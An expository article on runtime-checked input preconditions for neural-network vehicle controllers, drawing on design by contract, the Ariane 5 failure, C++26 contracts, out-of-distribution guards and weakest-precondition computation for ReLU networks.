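# Runtime-checked input preconditions for learned controllers

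## Learned controllers and the inputs they can handle

A runtime-checked input precondition is a condition that an input must meet before anyone may rely on how a program component handles it, together with code that tests the condition while the system runs. Programmers have long written such conditions for ordinary components. For example, a square-root routine needs a non-negative number, which one line of code can check. This is harder for a learned controller, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into control actions such as steering angles. Its developers fit many thousands of numerical weights to examples or experience instead of writing the rule down. The controller works on some inputs and fails on others, and nobody can list which ones.

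The notion of a precondition comes from design by contract, a discipline in software engineering. Machine learning provides detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but whether these can serve as preconditions depends on what "an input the controller can handle" means. People use that phrase for at least four different things.

### The controller in its loop

A controller works in a feedback loop: it takes a sensor reading and computes an action, and the action changes the world that the sensor measures next. For lane keeping, *Technical Report of Auriga's 1:10 Scale Autonomous Vehicle Robot* (2026) gives two basic feedback quantities. The cross-track error is the vehicle's sideways distance from the centre line of the lane, and the heading error is the angle between the vehicle's direction and the lane's. With these two numbers in hand, a steering rule can be very short. Katz, Corso and colleagues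 (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied an aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s under the rule

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the cross-track position, θ the heading error and φ the steering angle. The farther the aircraft is off to one side, the harder it steers to the other. Anyone can work out what the rule does for any p and θ.

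No one knows how to write a good rule by hand for turning camera pixels into steering commands, so engineers use a learned one. The whole function from sensor input to control action is called a policy, and there are two common ways to get it.

One way to train a controller is to have it copy a human driver. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, recorded about 72 hours of driving and paired camera frames with the driver's steering command at that moment. A training program ran each image through a network with about 250,000 weights, compared the network's steering command with the driver's, and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the squared difference. After many repetitions, the network could steer a real car from a single camera for about 98% of a typical trip in New Jersey. The method also works at small scale. In *A Low-Cost, Open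 Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) report that their miniature car follows printed streets with an average cross-track error of 6.1 cm, compared with 4.7 cm for the human demonstrations.

The other way is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put an untrained network into a small electric car on a 250-metre stretch of road. A safety driver took over whenever the car left its lane and could not recover, and the reward was the distance covered by then. The training program adjusted the network's weights to favour actions expected to lead to longer runs, and the car learned to follow the lane within a handful of attempts.

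However the policy was learned, its actions affect which inputs it gets next. Bojarski and colleagues point out that recordings of human driving alone are not enough, because the network must also learn to recover from mistakes. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few views from its edge. A small steering error then moves the car to where the images are less like those in the recordings and the next error is likely to be larger. To address this, they added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

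### An output for every input

A trained network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, such as replacing every negative number by zero (the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU). Each step yields a result for any number, so no input stops the network with an error the way a division by zero stops an ordinary program. In the car of Couto and colleagues, the last step maps the output into the interval from −1 to 1, and the software scales this to the steering limit of 45° on either side. A picture of a street, a picture of the ceiling and pure noise all produce a legal steering angle, so a check on the output's range always passes. When Bojarski and colleagues gave their network a picture of a forest with no road in it, the first layers held mostly noise. The last layer still computes a steering command from that noise.

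Much larger policies do no better. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested robot-arm policies that take a camera image and a written instruction and succeed more than 90% of the time on a standard benchmark. When they replaced the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movement. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the empty spot where it usually stood.

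For classifiers, networks that sort inputs into classes and attach a confidence to the answer, there is even a theorem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, considered a network with one output f_k for each class k, and the usual formula for its confidence in class k on an input z:

exp(f_k(z)) / Σ_r exp(f_r(z))

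When almost any input x is scaled up to αx, a ReLU network's confidence in some class tends to 1 as α grows. The network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is an affine function (linear plus a constant) on each. A ray running outward from the origin eventually stays in one region, where every f_k is a straight line in α. The line with the steepest slope rises further and further above the others, so the formula gives its class a confidence approaching 1.

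Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a ray through image space ends before α gets large. For unbounded inputs, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem by adding an extra class whose share dominates far from the data. But a steering policy like the one in the miniature car outputs only an angle, with no confidence attached, so "confident" can only mean that an angle computed from a meaningless image looks exactly like one computed from a good image.

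### Four meanings of "valid input"

The example from here on is a small imaginary vehicle that has a forward camera and drives at 0 to 15 m/s. Its policy sets the steering 20 times a second, using the current speed and the latest image. The vehicle must stay in its lane. Its makers trained the policy in dry daylight. At top speed the vehicle travels 75 cm between commands, so a few bad commands in a row can put a wheel over the line.

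Two comparisons are enough to check whether the speed is in its range. The image is much harder to check. Even the small images that Couto and colleagues use, at 160 by 120 pixels in three colours, consist of 57,600 numbers each. Katz and colleagues note that specifying the plausible inputs for their taxiing aircraft would require defining all images in pixel space that look like a runway. Nobody can do that, so people use one of four substitute definitions of a valid input.

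The *declared domain* is the set of operating conditions that the designers wrote down, such as daylight, a dry road and speeds up to 15 m/s. Safety engineers call it the "operational design domain", or ODD. People can read it and argue about it, but its terms describe the world, and images don't come labeled with road conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) declared a domain for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The domain included ranges for the aircraft's position and attitude, plus conditions such as clear daylight and no fog. They could check the position and attitude for every image, but they had no data on the weather.

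The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training inputs came, here the mixture of roads, hours and speeds that the training drives happened to produce. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019) explain in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* that engineers commonly treat the labelled data as the specification for vision, because a correctness specification is very hard to write from first principles. On that basis, engineers can use the training distribution to define valid inputs. But they know it only through samples, and it doesn't by itself separate valid inputs from invalid ones, so someone has to decide how rare a valid input can be. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) concede in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the border is fuzzy and that only the training inputs themselves are indisputably inside it.

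The *verified region* is the set of inputs or states for which someone has proved a property of the policy. An open-loop proof, in the terms of *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), concerns the network alone: every input in this set gives an output in that one. A closed-loop proof joins the network to the vehicle's dynamics and shows that the resulting path stays safe. Katz and colleagues produced a closed-loop proof for the taxiing aircraft. They cut the space of positions and headings into cells and worked out, for each cell c, a range containing every action the network could output there, and hence the cells that the aircraft might reach next. Then they set F(c) = 1 for every cell off the runway, and for all others

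F(c) = the maximum of F(c′) over the cells c′ reachable from c.

An aircraft that starts in a cell with F(c) = 0 provably never leaves the runway. For a cell with F(c) = 1, the calculation doesn't settle whether the aircraft stays on the runway, because it can count cells as reachable that the aircraft never reaches. An input outside the verified region may therefore be harmless.

These proofs also depend on an assumption about images. Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate plausible runway views for each state, and the guarantee covers the views that this generator can produce. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to lane following with a physical miniature car. They explicitly assume that every real image lies within a distance ε of some generated one. The proof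 does not cover real street views that the generator cannot approximate. For the imaginary vehicle, suppose that a proof of lane keeping covers speeds up to 8 m/s and ordinary midday views.

Last comes the *acceptable set*: the inputs on which the policy's action in fact meets the requirement, whether or not anyone knows it. Guérin and colleagues define the counterpart for a classifier f as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

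where Ω is an imagined oracle that always gives the right answer. Steering needs a looser version, because many angles will keep a vehicle in its lane, and an input is acceptable if the policy's angle is one of them. (How far ahead one looks is a real choice. A single wrong angle, held for a twentieth of a second, seldom takes a vehicle out of its lane, while ten in a row may.) Testers can sample the acceptable set by trying inputs and watching what happens. They cannot write it out.

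The ideal precondition is the set of inputs that the controller handles acceptably, but this set is specific to each network. In experiments with a miniature car, Couto and colleagues trained a compact network and a larger one on the same recordings, which contained 75 right turns and 10 left turns. The compact network completed three of the four routes and failed on the one with a left turn. The larger network completed only two, but managed all four when they added synthetic driving data. The track and its rules were the same throughout, so one declared domain corresponded to three different acceptable sets.

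A few inputs to the imaginary vehicle show how the four sets come apart.

| Input | Declared domain | Training distribution | Verified region | Acceptable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, dry straight road, 5 m/s | inside | inside | inside | inside |
| Dusk, dry road, 5 m/s; the policy steers well | outside | outside | outside | inside |
| Daylight with glare from a low sun, 10 m/s; the policy steers towards a reflection | inside | inside | outside | outside |
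| Noon, dry road, 14 m/s, though no training drive exceeded 12; the policy steers well | inside | outside | outside | inside |
| Wet road from a shower during the training drives, 5 m/s; the policy steers well | outside | inside | outside | inside |

The glare case is realistic, because a network can fail even on the kind of image it learned from. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that a finished classifier often gets some of its own training data wrong. Dario and colleagues measured a case like the wet road. When they compared their 12,212 training images with the domain they had declared, only 7,868, about 64%, lay inside it.

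Every input in the verified region is also in the acceptable set, provided that the proved property is the actual requirement and the proof's assumptions are true. A proof that small pixel noise changes the steering angle by less than two degrees doesn't show that an input is acceptable, because the angle may have been wrong even without the noise.

### Guards and their errors

An input is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD, if it comes from a different distribution than the training inputs. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) attributes OOD inputs in robotics to differences between the conditions of use and those the training data represent. These differences can affect how a scene looks, as with fog or a failing sensor, or what it contains. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues,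 2024) gives the example of an overturned truck, which is a familiar kind of object in an unfamiliar position.

The definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) data is hard to apply because it concerns where an input came from, which a single image does not reveal. A frame taken in a bright, dry tunnel during a rainy drive may look like any training frame. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise "difference in distribution" as a definition and separate four kinds of OOD data that researchers tend to conflate. Gradual change makes the definition harder still to apply. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small test photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Nothing in the photographs determines the step at which they became OOD, so somebody has to choose a cutoff.

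A *guard* is code that evaluates a precondition at run time, before the vehicle uses the policy's action. For the speed v, the guard is the test 0 ≤ v ≤ 15. For the image x, the guard usually computes a *score* s(x), which measures how unfamiliar the image is, and raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a *threshold* τ. The score may be as simple as how far the image's brightness is from the training average, or it may be computed from the activity inside the network.

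Such a guard can err in two ways. A *false alarm* is an alarm on an input that met the precondition, and a *missed violation* is silence on an input that did not. As rates:

- false-alarm rate = P( s(x) > τ, given that x meets the precondition )
- missed-violation rate = P( s(x) ≤ τ, given that x violates it )

Raising τ never increases the false-alarm rate and never decreases the missed-violation rate. At 20 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces an average of 12 false alarms a minute, too many for a vehicle that brakes at each one to be of much use. The alarms tend to come in bursts because neighbouring frames are similar.

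Both rates also mean nothing unless the precondition is stated, because the same guard run on the same images can score differently under the declared domain and the acceptable set. An alarm on the dusk image is correct under the declared domain but false under the acceptable set, since the policy was steering well. If the guard raises no alarm on the glare image, it is right by the declared domain but has missed a violation of the acceptable set.

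Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that a detector flags against the share of familiar inputs that it flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random OOD input higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. If three familiar images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and two OOD images score 0.4 and 0.9, the OOD image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

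AUROC is convenient but easy to overrate. It depends on which OOD images the tester collected, and static noise is far easier to detect than dusk. It also averages over detection thresholds, including ones that no one would use in a vehicle. The calculation doesn't include the policy's steering, so even an AUROC of 1 provides no evidence about whether the vehicle stays in its lane.

Suppose the makers of the vehicle want a contract guaranteeing that their policy will keep the lane as long as the caller, the software that passes it the speed and the image, meets a stated precondition. It is unclear what precondition they could truthfully state, because nobody can write down the set of acceptable inputs. If an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector raises an alarm at dusk, it is also unclear whether the caller has broken the contract or the vehicle has only met a kind of image that was missing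 from its training.

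## Preconditions in design by contract, and who must ensure them

Whether a caller has broken a contract depends on what the contract asked of the caller. Design by contract has definite rules for this, and they build on a piece of notation from logic. Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote

P {Q} R

to mean that if condition P is true before program Q starts, then condition R is true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R the postcondition, and programmers now call the whole expression a Hoare triple. Suppose that one line of the vehicle's software computes the distance d, in metres, that the vehicle covers in a twentieth of a second at speed v. Then this triple is true:

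0 ≤ v ≤ 15 {d := v/20} 0 ≤ d ≤ 0.75

Hoare's axiom for assignments gives a way to check the precondition 0 ≤ v ≤ 15. Replacing d with v/20 in the postcondition gives 0 ≤ v/20 ≤ 0.75, which is equivalent to that precondition. It is also the most permissive precondition that guarantees the postcondition, which later authors call the weakest precondition.

A triple covers only runs that start with P true and eventually finish. At v = 40, P is false and the line computes d = 2, but the triple is still true. Hoare's worked example divides x by y by subtracting y from x until the remainder is smaller than y. He proved that the quotient and remainder are then correct for all non-negative whole numbers, with no further precondition. When y = 0, the subtraction changes nothing and the loop runs forever, but the proof still holds because it covers only runs that end. Guaranteeing an answer requires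 adding the precondition y > 0.

Hoare also gave a rule for chaining programs. If the first program's postcondition is the second program's precondition, running them in order establishes the second's postcondition whenever the first's precondition holds.

### From a triple to a contract

A triple does not specify who must make P true. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, settled this by analogy with commercial contracts. A courier firm in Paris agrees to deliver a package within four hours. The customer must provide a package of at most 5 kg and at most 2 metres in each dimension, and pay 100 francs. These requirements bind the customer and benefit the firm, which need not handle packages that are too big, too heavy or unpaid for. In software, the calling code takes the customer's role and the routine it calls takes the firm's.

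Meyer built the idea into a programming language, Eiffel. In that notation, a contract for the imaginary vehicle's policy could begin with the range of the speed:

```
steer (v: REAL; x: IMAGE): REAL
    require
        0 <= v and v <= 15
    do
        ... run the network ...
    ensure
        -45 <= Result and Result <= 45
    end
```

The `require` clause holds the precondition and the `ensure` clause holds the postcondition. Both belong to the interface, which programmers of the calling code can read, while the body between them stays private. Leaving out `require` is equivalent to writing `require True`, which means the routine must handle any input. With the clause in place, a call at v = 16 violates the precondition, so the routine can return a good angle, return a bad angle or crash without breaking the contract.

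A range check on the network's output is a nearly worthless postcondition, because the output always passes. The makers would like to promise that the vehicle stays in its lane, but that concerns the next few seconds of driving, and no code can check it when the routine returns.

### The rules of blame

To *ensure* a precondition is to make it true, whether by testing before each call or in some other way. Meyer points out that a caller needs no test if the context already implies the condition, for instance because an earlier routine has it as a postcondition. If a speed governor guarantees v ≤ 15, the steering loop can skip that check. Likewise, a vehicle that never leaves a warehouse meets a "no rain" condition without a rain sensor.

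Every contract violation counts as a bug. The bug is in the caller if the precondition was false, and in the routine if the precondition was true but the postcondition was false. Unusual but expected events, such as a user typing a negative amount into a banking program, are not violations. According to *ET*, the online tutorial for Eiffel, programmers should handle them with ordinary `if` statements.

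The body of the routine should not test the precondition again. Meyer calls this an absolute rule and contrasts it with defensive programming, the habit of checking everything everywhere. Redundant checks add code, which creates more places for mistakes. The routine also often could not do anything sensible about a bad input. Meyer's example is a general-purpose stack, a list from which programs take the most recently added item. If a program tries to take an item from an empty stack, only the author of that program can know what should happen. Similarly, a steering network in fog cannot determine whether to brake or pull over, because that depends on the traffic behind, and the network gets no data about that traffic.

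This affects what a guard means, even when two guards compute exactly the same thing. The calling code can run the guard itself, call the policy only if the condition holds, and do something else if it doesn't. Then the precondition is never violated, and a failed test is an ordinary event. Alternatively, the compiler can insert the test at the entry to the routine to monitor the contract. A failure there means the calling code has a bug.

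Under Meyer's "No Hidden Clauses" rule, a caller who meets every stated condition is entitled to the result, and the supplier cannot add conditions afterwards. Suppose the vehicle's contract promises lane keeping throughout the declared domain and does not exclude low sun. If glare then misleads the policy while the stated conditions are met, the makers are responsible for the bug.

A further rule, good faith, requires that an honest caller be able to satisfy the contract. *ET* concludes that everything mentioned in a precondition must be available to the caller. If a routine requires n > 0 and n is a private variable of the routine's class, the caller cannot tell whether a call is correct.

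Even a condition that the caller can test may not stay true. Meyer describes a queue with limited space that several processors share. One processor finds room, but another fills the last place before the first can insert its item. Meyer concluded that preconditions may need a different interpretation in parallel computation. The vehicle's surroundings also change while its software runs, so a weather check at the start of a trip can be out of date ten minutes later. A guard on the image partly avoids this problem because it tests the same image that the policy will use, and an image in memory does not change.

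### Ariane 5

A well-known failure involving an unstated range precondition is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and motion. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It converted the horizontal bias, a value related to horizontal velocity, from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded that limit.

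The engineers had found seven variables whose conversion could fail, and had protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload under 80%, and because they reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4. But the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the reasoning.

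The specification also required the processor to shut down after any such error. Its writers had random hardware faults in mind, which an identical backup unit handles well. But the backup was running the same software and had failed in the same way a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic output from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up. The calculation that caused the failure had no use after lift-off, but was still running because Ariane 4 had once needed it in case of a late hold in the countdown.

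Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, called this a failure to specify reused code. They held that the conversion routine should have carried the precondition

horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias

and that contracts would "probably" have prevented the crash. They did not expect the check to run in flight, given the limits on computing time. Testing with the checks switched on might have caught the error, but they put most weight on reviewers, who would have gone through every call, asked whether it met the precondition, and noticed that on Ariane 5 it did not.

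Garlington (1997), in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, disputed nearly every step of this argument. He argued that the proposed precondition was wrong because it applied to an integer, although the fault arose while the software was converting a floating-point number to an integer, and because it had no lower bound, so a large negative number would have passed. He also argued that the unit's supplier could not have evaluated even a correct condition without the Ariane 5 flight profile, which it did not have, and that a test of the whole system with realistic flight data would have exposed the fault without contracts. Jézéquel and Meyer answered that Garlington and others had read too much into the paper. Jézéquel described it as "much less ambitious" than the critique assumed. In a newsgroup post, *Re: Critique of Ariane 5 paper* (1997), Meyer denied that the paper presented contracts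 as the only method that could have found the flaw, and called such a claim silly.

Garlington is right about the code, but his point about the flight profile matters more. A precondition helps only if it reaches somebody who knows the relevant facts. Other software in the same unit called the conversion. That software could have compared a number with 32,767, but it had no influence on the trajectory. The people who planned the trajectory worked elsewhere and needed the condition stated as a limit on horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds of flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board asked for something very close to this, a mandatory "declaration of limitation" for every mission-critical device, listing the restrictions on its use. Such a declaration is a precondition addressed to the people who deploy the device, and it supports Jézéquel and Meyer's general claim better than their own line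 of code does.

### Ignore, report or stop

On Ariane 5 the software detected the error, and the response to it did the damage. In Eiffel, the response to a violated assertion depends on a compiler option, which developers set separately for each class (a unit of code). As *ET* lists them, the levels are:

- `no`: assertions have no effect at run time
- `require`: the program checks preconditions when a routine starts (the default)
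- `ensure`: it also checks postconditions when the routine ends
- `invariant`: it also checks conditions that must hold for every object of the class
- `all`: it also checks assertions inside routine bodies, such as those on loops

A detected violation raises an exception. Unless the programmer has written code to retry, the program prints an error trace and terminates. The tutorial recommends the highest level of assertion checking during development and, usually, `no` or `require` in the released product. The justification is that in a correct system the assertions always hold, so checking them does not change what the system does.

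That argument does not apply to conditions on a camera image. Programming mistakes don't determine whether the next image shows glare, so the check would still be needed even if the calling code had no bugs. Switching the check off would change how the vehicle behaves.

The C++26 draft adds contracts to C++, the language of much control software. Programmers can attach preconditions (`pre`) and postconditions (`post`) to a function's declaration and place assertions (`contract_assert`) in its body. In the design that the standards committee finalised in March 2026, each check runs in one of four modes. Under *ignore*, the program skips the check. Under *observe*, it evaluates the condition, reports any failure to a handler function and continues. Under *enforce*, it reports the failure and then terminates, and under *quick-enforce* it terminates without a report. The build settings determine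 the mode, so two teams can compile the same function and get one program that stops at v = 16 and another that keeps steering.

This freedom has long been disputed. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done!* that the committee approved the final draft in March by 114 votes to 12, with 3 abstentions, and that the opposition came mainly from people with sustained concerns about contracts. The national standards bodies then voted on the document and sent it back, for the first time in the history of C++. The French trade-press article *Le projet C++26 a échoué au vote de l'ISO* attributes the failure to disagreement over how the checks should execute and what their semantics should be. Sutter (2026) reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* that the committee adopted an extension to contracts at its November meeting, wrote a rationale for the national bodies and declared the technical work complete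 a second time. The committee plans another approval ballot, so C++26 still lacks final approval in early December 2026.

None of the modes would be enough for the vehicle. If the software ignores a violation, or reports it and continues, the policy steers on a meaningless image. If it terminates the steering program at 15 m/s, the vehicle keeps moving with no steering control. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best-effort data. A moving vehicle needs a further response, usually handing control to a fallback controller.

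### Who calls a policy?

In the vehicle's source code, the caller is a loop that reads the speedometer and the camera and calls `steer` 20 times a second. The loop only passes on what it receives, so it can compare v with 15 but has no way to make the road dry.

The camera cannot ensure the precondition either, because it turns all incoming light into numbers and cannot reject any of it. The software that drives it can at least ensure that each image is complete and recent. Some vehicles have a perception module between the camera and the controller, a program that turns the image into quantities such as the cross-track error. Its makers can promise a range for those quantities, and by Hoare's rule for chaining programs, that promise can serve as the controller's precondition. But the perception module then needs a precondition on its own images, and someone must ensure that one too.

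The mission planner and the operator decide when and where the vehicle drives, so they are responsible for ensuring daylight and dry roads. The mission planner, the software that chooses routes and departure times, has access to a clock and a weather forecast. The operator, the person or company that sends the vehicle out, can read the declared domain and keep the vehicle at home when conditions fall outside it. Different parties are therefore responsible for different clauses of the precondition.

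| Clause of the precondition | Who can ensure it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Speed between 0 and 15 m/s | control software | limits the speed |
| Image complete and less than 50 ms old | camera software | checks size and time stamp |
| Daylight and dry road | planner and operator | choose the hour and the route, cancel trips |
| Image similar to the training images | nobody in advance | a guard can test each image on arrival |
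| Policy will steer acceptably on this image | nobody | no known test decides it |

The speed clause is a contract between two programs in Meyer's sense, but the weather clause is not obviously a contract. According to *ET*, an assertion governs the relationship between two software modules, not between software and a human or an external device. This is because if a violation is always a bug in the caller, the caller must be something that can have bugs, which rain is not. On this view, a wet road is an expected event that programmers should handle with ordinary control flow, like a negative amount typed by a user at a bank terminal. A policy that takes its input from a camera would then have no caller to hold responsible for the scene in front of it.

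The tutorial's own examples are a little more permissive. One routine reads a character from a file and has the precondition that the file is readable. The file's status is external to the program, and someone else may change it between the caller's check and the read. The routine keeps the precondition anyway and catches the exception in the rare case that this happens. So a precondition may concern the outside world, provided that some piece of software can check it and be responsible for ensuring it.

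Engineers of embedded systems, where software always deals with physical surroundings, have a more thorough reply. In the theory of assume-guarantee contracts, which Albert Benveniste and colleagues developed, the second party is the component's whole environment. A *behaviour* in this theory is a complete history of all the variables that matter, here the light, the road surface, the images, the speeds, the steering angles and the vehicle's positions. A contract is a pair (A, G). A is the set of behaviours that satisfy the assumptions about the environment, and G is the set that satisfy the guarantee. Write M for the behaviours that the component permits and E for those that the environment permits. The component fulfils the contract if

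M ∩ A ⊆ G

and the environment is a legitimate one if E ⊆ A. When the two run together, only behaviours in M ∩ E can occur. These all lie in M ∩ A, and therefore in G. For the vehicle, A could contain every history with daylight, a dry road and speeds up to 15 m/s, and G every history in which the vehicle stays in its lane. The camera, the planner and the weather are all part of E.

This answers the formal objection, since the mathematics doesn't require the other party to be a program. But it doesn't settle who is responsible when it rains. E ⊆ A is a claim about the world that some person or firm has to make, and they may be wrong, as the Ariane partners were about horizontal velocity. For the vehicle, the operator is the most natural party to make that claim. The theory also leaves open whether anyone can evaluate A while the vehicle is moving. It allows a dry road as an assumption even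 if the vehicle can't detect water, but a runtime guard needs a way to detect it.

### Preconditions in the network's own terms

Engineers could avoid words like "dry" altogether and state the precondition as a limit on a score computed inside the network. Let h(x) stand for the numbers in the network's last hidden layer when it processes the image x. The precondition could then require

s(h(x)) ≤ τ

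where s measures how far those numbers are from the ones that the training images produced. Code can evaluate this on every image. But h(x) is exactly the sort of private quantity that the good-faith rule excludes.

The makers can easily fix this defect by publishing a function, say `familiar(x)`, that runs the network and returns true or false. Eiffel allows function calls in assertions. Meyer's example is the condition that a graph contains no cycles, which a function checks with an algorithm the caller need not understand. Meyer insists that such functions be of "unimpeachable quality" and leave the program's state unchanged. `familiar` changes nothing, and it cannot be wrong as long as the contract refers to the function itself, because an image then counts as familiar if the function returns true. The makers then bear the risk, since they have promised good steering on every image that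 passes.

A threshold on hidden-layer activity therefore meets the rule as written but only partly achieves its purpose, which is a contract that an honest caller can satisfy. The calling code can test each image and decline to call the policy when the test fails, just as a program can decline to insert an item into a full queue. That is a legitimate way to ensure a precondition, provided the vehicle has a fallback action for the next twentieth of a second. But callers can't use the test to plan ahead. An operator can't use it to find out whether a trip at dusk next Tuesday will comply, and neither can a reviewer of the kind Jézéquel and Meyer had in mind, who goes through the calls before launch. Retraining may also change the result for the same image. A contract for both the calling code and the operator would need a condition on the world as well as one on the function.

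Some contracts expose the insides of a neural network, but they address a different caller. Ahmed, Imtiaz and colleagues wrote 15 contracts for Keras, a software library for building and training networks, in *Design by Contract for Deep Learning APIs* (2023). One precondition on the training routine requires the values in the training data to span a range of at most 2, which catches a programmer who has forgotten to rescale pixel values from 0–255. One postcondition fails if the error on held-out data rises from one round of training to the next while the error on the training data does not. A routine's arguments and return value are not enough to express such conditions, so Ahmed and colleagues made properties of the model and its training available as variables for contracts to use.

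In tests, the contracts caught 259 of 272 faulty programs and raised false alarms on 18 of 257 correct ones, mostly because of randomness in training. A correct program cannot violate a contract in Meyer's sense, but several of these conditions are rules of thumb, such as keeping the learning rate below 0.01. The rule about blame still works well here, because the caller is a programmer who wrote the faulty line and can correct it. All 15 contracts apply to building and training a network, and none restricts the images that the finished network receives on the road.

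## Deriving a precondition from the network or the task

Before restricting the images that reach a finished network, someone has to find the right restriction. For ordinary programs, it can be calculated as the *weakest precondition*, which Edsger Dijkstra defined in 1975. The weakest precondition of a program S for a postcondition R, written wp(S, R), is the set of all starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. Any other sufficient precondition describes only part of this set. Unlike a Hoare triple, wp(S, R) also requires that the program ends, which a network always does.

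For a network f and a set O of permitted outputs, the weakest precondition is the set of all x with f(x) in O. Mathematicians call this set the preimage of O. The calculation runs backwards, because for two programs in a row

wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R)).

One can derive a precondition for a network's layers much as one would for a program. One starts from the condition on the output, works out which values of the last hidden layer guarantee it, and continues back through the layers to the input.

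### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to work by hand has one input x, two ReLU neurons and the output

y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

Each neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, when it passes its input through unchanged. This gives three cases:

- for x below 0, both neurons are off and y = 0
- for x from 0 to 1, only ReLU(x) is on and y = x
- for x above 1, both are on and y = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x

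The graph rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 1 and then falls. Suppose the postcondition is y ≥ 0.5. This requires x ≥ 0.5 on the rising side and x ≤ 1.5 on the falling side, so the weakest precondition is 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1.5. A guard can check this with two comparisons.

If the postcondition is instead that y is at most 0.5, the weakest precondition is x ≤ 0.5 or x ≥ 1.5. No single range can express this, because any range that includes both parts also includes x = 1, where y = 1. Any range that contains no bad input must leave out one part entirely.

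A `require` clause can join two pieces with "or", but the number of pieces grows quickly with depth. If 2y is fed into a second copy of the same network, the final output has two peaks, at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, and is at most 0.5 on three pieces: x ≤ 0.25, 0.75 ≤ x ≤ 1.25 and x ≥ 1.75. Each further copy doubles the number of peaks. Ten copies have only 20 neurons in total, but the precondition for an output of at most 0.5 has 513 pieces.

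The same thing happens in larger networks. N neurons that are each on or off have up to 2^N patterns, and for any one pattern the network is an affine function. A linear condition on the output then holds on a flat-sided region of inputs, called a polytope, and the weakest precondition is the union of these polytopes. Many patterns never occur (in the two-neuron network, the second neuron is never on while the first is off), but the number that do can still be large. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer analysed aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLU neurons and only a few numbers as input. For one of these networks, they found 49,428 separate regions where the advice broke the safety requirement. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing a preimage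 exactly is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting all solutions of a logical formula.

### Bounding the set from inside and outside

Researchers therefore use approximations. An inner approximation contains only inputs whose outputs meet the postcondition, though not all of them, so a guard based on it never misses a violation but may raise false alarms. An outer approximation contains all such inputs and possibly some others, so a guard based on it never raises false alarms but may miss violations.

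The usual technique bounds each neuron's output above and below by straight lines. In the earlier two-neuron network, with x between 0 and 2 and the postcondition y ≤ 0.5, the first neuron is on throughout and contributes x. The second switches on at x = 1, but its output always lies between 0 and the line x/2. So y lies between x − 2(x/2) = 0 and x − 0 = x. The upper line is at most 0.5 when x ≤ 0.5, which proves that the inputs from 0 to 0.5 are good. The lower line is never above 0.5, so the outer approximation is still the whole range from 0 to 2. At this stage, a guard using the inner approximation would reject x = 1.8, although y is 0.2 there.

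The algorithm fixes this by splitting the problem at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on. To the left, the neuron is off and y is exactly x. To the right, y is exactly 2 − x. The inner approximation then consists of two intervals, from 0 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2, which together are the exact answer. In a larger network, the algorithm splits one neuron after another until the approximation is good enough or time runs out.

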